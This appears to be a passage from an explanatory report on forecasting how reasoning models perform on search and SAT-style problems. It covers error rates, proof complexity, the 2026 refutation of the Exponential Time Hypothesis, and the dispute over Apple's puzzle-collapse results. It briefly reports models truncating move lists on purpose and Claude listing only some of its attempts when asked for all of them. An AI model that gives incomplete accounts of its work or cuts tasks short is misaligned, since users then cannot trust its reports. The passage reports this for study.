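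Let q be the probability that the searcher keeps the option leading to a particular solution at any one choice. It reaches that solution only if it keeps the right option every time, so the probabilities multiply. With d − 1 chances to go wrong, it finds the solution with probability q^(d−1) and misses it with probability 1 − q^(d−1). If there are m solutions and the searcher misses each one independently, it misses them all with probability (1 − q^(d−1))^m. Its probability of success is therefore:

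p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

(Lu and colleagues use d − 1 although the tree they describe has d choices. One more factor of q makes little difference.)

The table gives calculated scores for a searcher that keeps the right option 95% of the time and one that keeps it 99% of the time. A systematic searcher would score 100% throughout.

| Depth | q = 0.95, one solution | q = 0.95, ten solutions | q = 0.99, one solution | q = 0.99, ten solutions |
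|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99.1% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 14% | 77% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 80 | 1.7% | 16% | 45% | 99.8% |

All three searchers look perfect on a test of depth 10 with ten solutions per problem, but at depth 80 one of them fails five times out of six. Adding more solutions delays the decline in success but doesn't prevent it. When success is unlikely, its probability p is roughly m × q^(d−1), so at q = 0.95 ten times as many solutions offset about 45 more levels.

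A forecaster therefore has to measure q on problems with few solutions, and even then the result is imprecise. Suppose a model solves 91 of 100 problems with depth 10 and one solution each, which gives a q of 0.99. Its true accuracy could easily be 88% or 94%. The forecast for depth 80 would then be 33% or 58%.

The comparison with a systematic searcher also assumes more than d × 2^d steps, which is about 44 trillion at depth 40. Even if each step took only one token, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's limit of 65,536 tokens would cover a full search only to depth 12. On deeper trees, being systematic won't help a model much unless it also prunes well. The formula also ignores shared branches. If several solutions lie in the same part of the tree, one early mistake can make the searcher miss them all.

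### How models lose their way

Lu and colleagues tested six reasoning models on eight tasks that have standard procedures, such as finding prime factors, counting islands on a grid and playing the Game of 24. They had the models write their steps in a fixed notation that a program could check, and sorted the mistakes into eight types.

| Class | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Leaves the bounds of the problem | Refers to characters beyond the end of a string |
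| | Skips part of the search | Lists only some of the required permutations |
| | Backtracks incorrectly | Returns to the wrong partial solution |
| Unnecessary exploration | Revisits a state | Claude 3.7 Sonnet keeps trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19 |
| | Gets stuck in a loop | QwQ-32B repeats the same two ideas about 90 times and runs out of tokens |
| Evaluation error | Uses an outdated state | Puts points into a new cluster after merging them into another |
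| | Carries out a step wrongly | Makes a mistake in dividing a large number |
| | Draws a conclusion that doesn't match the trace | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists only a few of its attempts when asked for all of them |

The formula directly covers only skipped branches. Incorrect backtracking and faulty steps can also make a model miss the solution, as happened when DeepSeek-R1 misread a clause, so they would lower the measured q. Repetition instead uses up tokens without removing a branch.

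The researchers then asked the models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of which could be identical, and measured the share they found. This task is a good choice because it avoids the plateau in the table. Under the formula's assumptions, a searcher finds an average share of q^(d−1), however many solutions there are. The share fell for all six models as the number of orderings grew, and fell faster for smaller models. It stayed high longest for OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

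The decline is in the direction the formula predicts, but output length could produce a similar one. Writing out all 5,040 orderings of seven different items at 14 tokens each would take about 70,000 tokens, and the open models in the test had a limit of 32,768. The formula also assumes that q is constant throughout the search, whereas a model may well make more mistakes as its trace gets longer.

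### What proof theory adds

Proof theory sets lower limits on how many steps a search must take, even if it never makes a mistake. When DPLL or a conflict-learning solver shows that a formula has no solution, its run amounts to a proof by resolution, the rule that combined clauses 1 and 2 into ¬a ∨ ¬x in the worked example. The proof keeps combining clauses until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

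DPLL produces tree-like proofs, in which each derived clause can be used only once, so a clause needed twice has to be derived twice. Conflict learning stores clauses and can reuse them. Suppose a proof has 20 intermediate results, and each one after the first uses the previous one twice. With reuse, that takes 20 derivations. A tree-like proof needs two copies of the 19th result, four of the 18th and so on, for a total of 1,048,575 derivations.

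In the worked example, a luckier order of choices kept DPLL from repeating itself, but for some formulas no order can. One such family, the Ordering Principle, describes a set of n elements in which every element has a smaller one, which is impossible because a finite ordered set must have a smallest element. Researchers already knew that these formulas have short resolution proofs but only exponentially long tree-like ones. However, the existing comparison of DPLL with conflict learning assumed a solver that always guesses the best variable to branch on, which no real solver does.

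*An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh, March 2026) removed that assumption. It proves that a fully specified conflict-learning solver, with no lucky guesses, solves Ordering Principle formulas in polynomial time, while every version of DPLL needs exponential time. The solver prefers variables from its most recently learned clauses, tries the value false first and restarts after every conflict. The theorem lists every clause the solver learns, in order. The first clause means that some element other than the last is smaller than element 1. For 20 elements, the formula has 380 variables and the solver learns only 187 clauses.

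A reasoning model could write each of those clauses as a short sentence and fit them all into an ordinary trace. A model that backtracked without learning would fail on much smaller sets. A model might also use the fact that every finite set has a smallest element and skip the search.

Conflict learning also has limits. Some formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs, including the parity puzzles on expander graphs that Verma gave to Nemotron 3 Ultra. Suppose that the shortest proof for n variables has 2^(n/10) lines and each line takes 10 tokens. A limit of 65,536 tokens would be enough for 126 variables, and doubling the limit would add only 10 more. Short proofs can also be hard to find. Samar and colleagues note that no deterministic algorithm can always find short resolution proofs efficiently unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check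 is also quick to solve.

A trace that used only resolution would inherit all these limits. However, the limits apply only to proofs, and a model can write "unsatisfiable" without proving it. A model can also use short arguments that resolution can reproduce only at much greater length. For example, resolution needs an exponentially long proof to show that the unsolvable parity puzzles are unsolvable, but a model can show this by adding up the counts. Each true edge adds one to the count at both of its ends, so the total must be even, while the requirements in these puzzles add up to an odd number.

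The bounds are therefore more useful for ruling out a method than for predicting where a model will fail. A model that reliably proved large expander puzzles unsolvable in short traces could not be using DPLL or conflict learning alone, but a model could fail on them for many reasons.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Until October 2026, forecasters could use the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a limit on every algorithm. It held that, for some constant c above zero, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst formulas with n variables. Because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, the hypothesis implied that traces that reliably solved such formulas would have to grow exponentially with n, whatever method the model used.

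As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the algorithm with which OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month handles formulas with n variables, m clauses and any fixed number k of literals per clause in time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The fraction log log n / √log n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any constant c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. This proof is also machine-checked. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), a simpler refutation existed by late November.

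Forecasts that relied on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, but they may still be right. Fortnow makes the same point about the many results in complexity theory that assumed the hypothesis and now need another argument.

The refutation changes almost nothing for problems of the sizes used to test language models. If the constant hidden in the exponent were 1, the exponent for 1,000 variables would be about 1.05n, which is no better than trying all 2^n assignments. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (November 2026) that the algorithm "will never beat" conflict learning in practice.

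The algorithm also doesn't make other hard problems easier. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new method gives no advantage, and P versus NP remains open. The resolution bounds still hold because they never depended on the hypothesis, but they apply only to solvers that work by resolution. Two models refuted the hypothesis by finding new algorithms, which weakens any forecast that assumes models will stick to known ones.

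### The dispute over puzzle collapse

The best-known evidence of a sharp limit comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

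On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Traces grew longer as the puzzles got bigger but became shorter near that size, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at about eight disks, which take at least 255 moves. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

This last result suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure, not searching for one. A small, constant error rate per move could look like a collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 1.7% of twelve-disk puzzles. A constant rate does not explain, however, why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

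Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests for the failures that Shojaee and colleagues reported. Models sometimes cut their lists of moves short on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted models as failing these puzzles. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

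The objection about River Crossing is decisive for the larger puzzles. The objection about output length is only partly right, because a nine-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 5,100 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of 10 per move, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 were allowed 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models judge their own limits badly.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together had trouble from four disks onwards, often moving the same disks back and forth legally. On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs once the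 researchers used only solvable ones.

Newer models may still have this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), an April study of nine puzzles with models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi drops sharply as solutions get longer. None of these tests includes a model from the second half of 2026, so the specific puzzle sizes at which models fail are probably out of date.

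The most awkward result for forecasting is that Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing examples are rare in training data, and they warn that a puzzle's difficulty for a model need not match its computational complexity. Lawsen instead argues that the Tower of Hanoi requires many moves but hardly any decisions. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise argues that the number of available actions limits what a model can learn, as do the solution's length and how local each move's effects are. The Tower of Hanoi never has more than three legal moves at a time, whereas the first crossing with three pairs and a two-person boat has 21 possible groups before the safety rule excludes some.

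If models fail because a puzzle is unfamiliar, more examples should fix the problem without any change in how they search. If they fail because of the number of choices, a new puzzle with equally many choices should be just as hard. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by disguising a familiar puzzle while keeping its search tree the same.

### Trace length against search effort

A model that followed a search algorithm should write more when the algorithm requires more work. But on SAT problems, Nemotron's trace lengths did not track how much work a solver had to do, and R1's traces stayed long on problems that solvers finish quickly. The evidence from River Crossing is more mixed. Gemini used the most tokens, and failed most often, with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. It used far fewer tokens with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, even though that solution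 takes nearly 200 crossings.

A boat for four makes searching unnecessary, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is over. Everyone stays with their agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. A boat for three holds only one pair and one other person, so this pattern doesn't work. Gemini's traces therefore seem to have been long where it had to search and short where it could repeat a pattern. A blind breadth-first search would show the opposite, because 100 pairs can be in far more positions than five. This evidence is only suggestive, since Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran each puzzle ten times and did not measure how much work a solver would need.

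Short traces are also ambiguous to a forecaster, because a model may produce one when a problem is easy or when it stops early without solving it. In Apple's experiments, traces got shorter on the puzzles that the models could no longer solve, whereas an exhaustive search would have continued to the token limit.

### Models that change their method

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and listing them would take more than 300,000 tokens at Lawsen's rate. A forecast based on that figure would be right for a model that has to write every move, but not for one that may answer with a program. If the model can also call a SAT solver, the relevant limit is the solver's. Samar and colleagues point out that modern solvers routinely handle practical formulas with millions of variables, so the main risk is that the model will translate the problem into a formula incorrectly.

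Models also change methods even when they have no tools, as R1 did on formulas and menu puzzles. A forecast based on one algorithm therefore has to specify which tools the model may use and how likely the model is to follow that algorithm on the problem.

Under such fixed conditions, researchers could test whether knowing the algorithm improves a forecast by comparing it with a forecast from a simple curve that relates a model's accuracy to the number of variables. Formulas with irrelevant pairs of variables, like b and c in the worked example, would distinguish the two forecasts. The curve would predict the same decline whether or not the added variables matter. Irrelevant pairs should slow a DPLL-like search that branches on them first, but hardly affect one that learns from its conflicts. Researchers could write down all three predictions, for accuracy and for trace length, before running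 the model on larger formulas.
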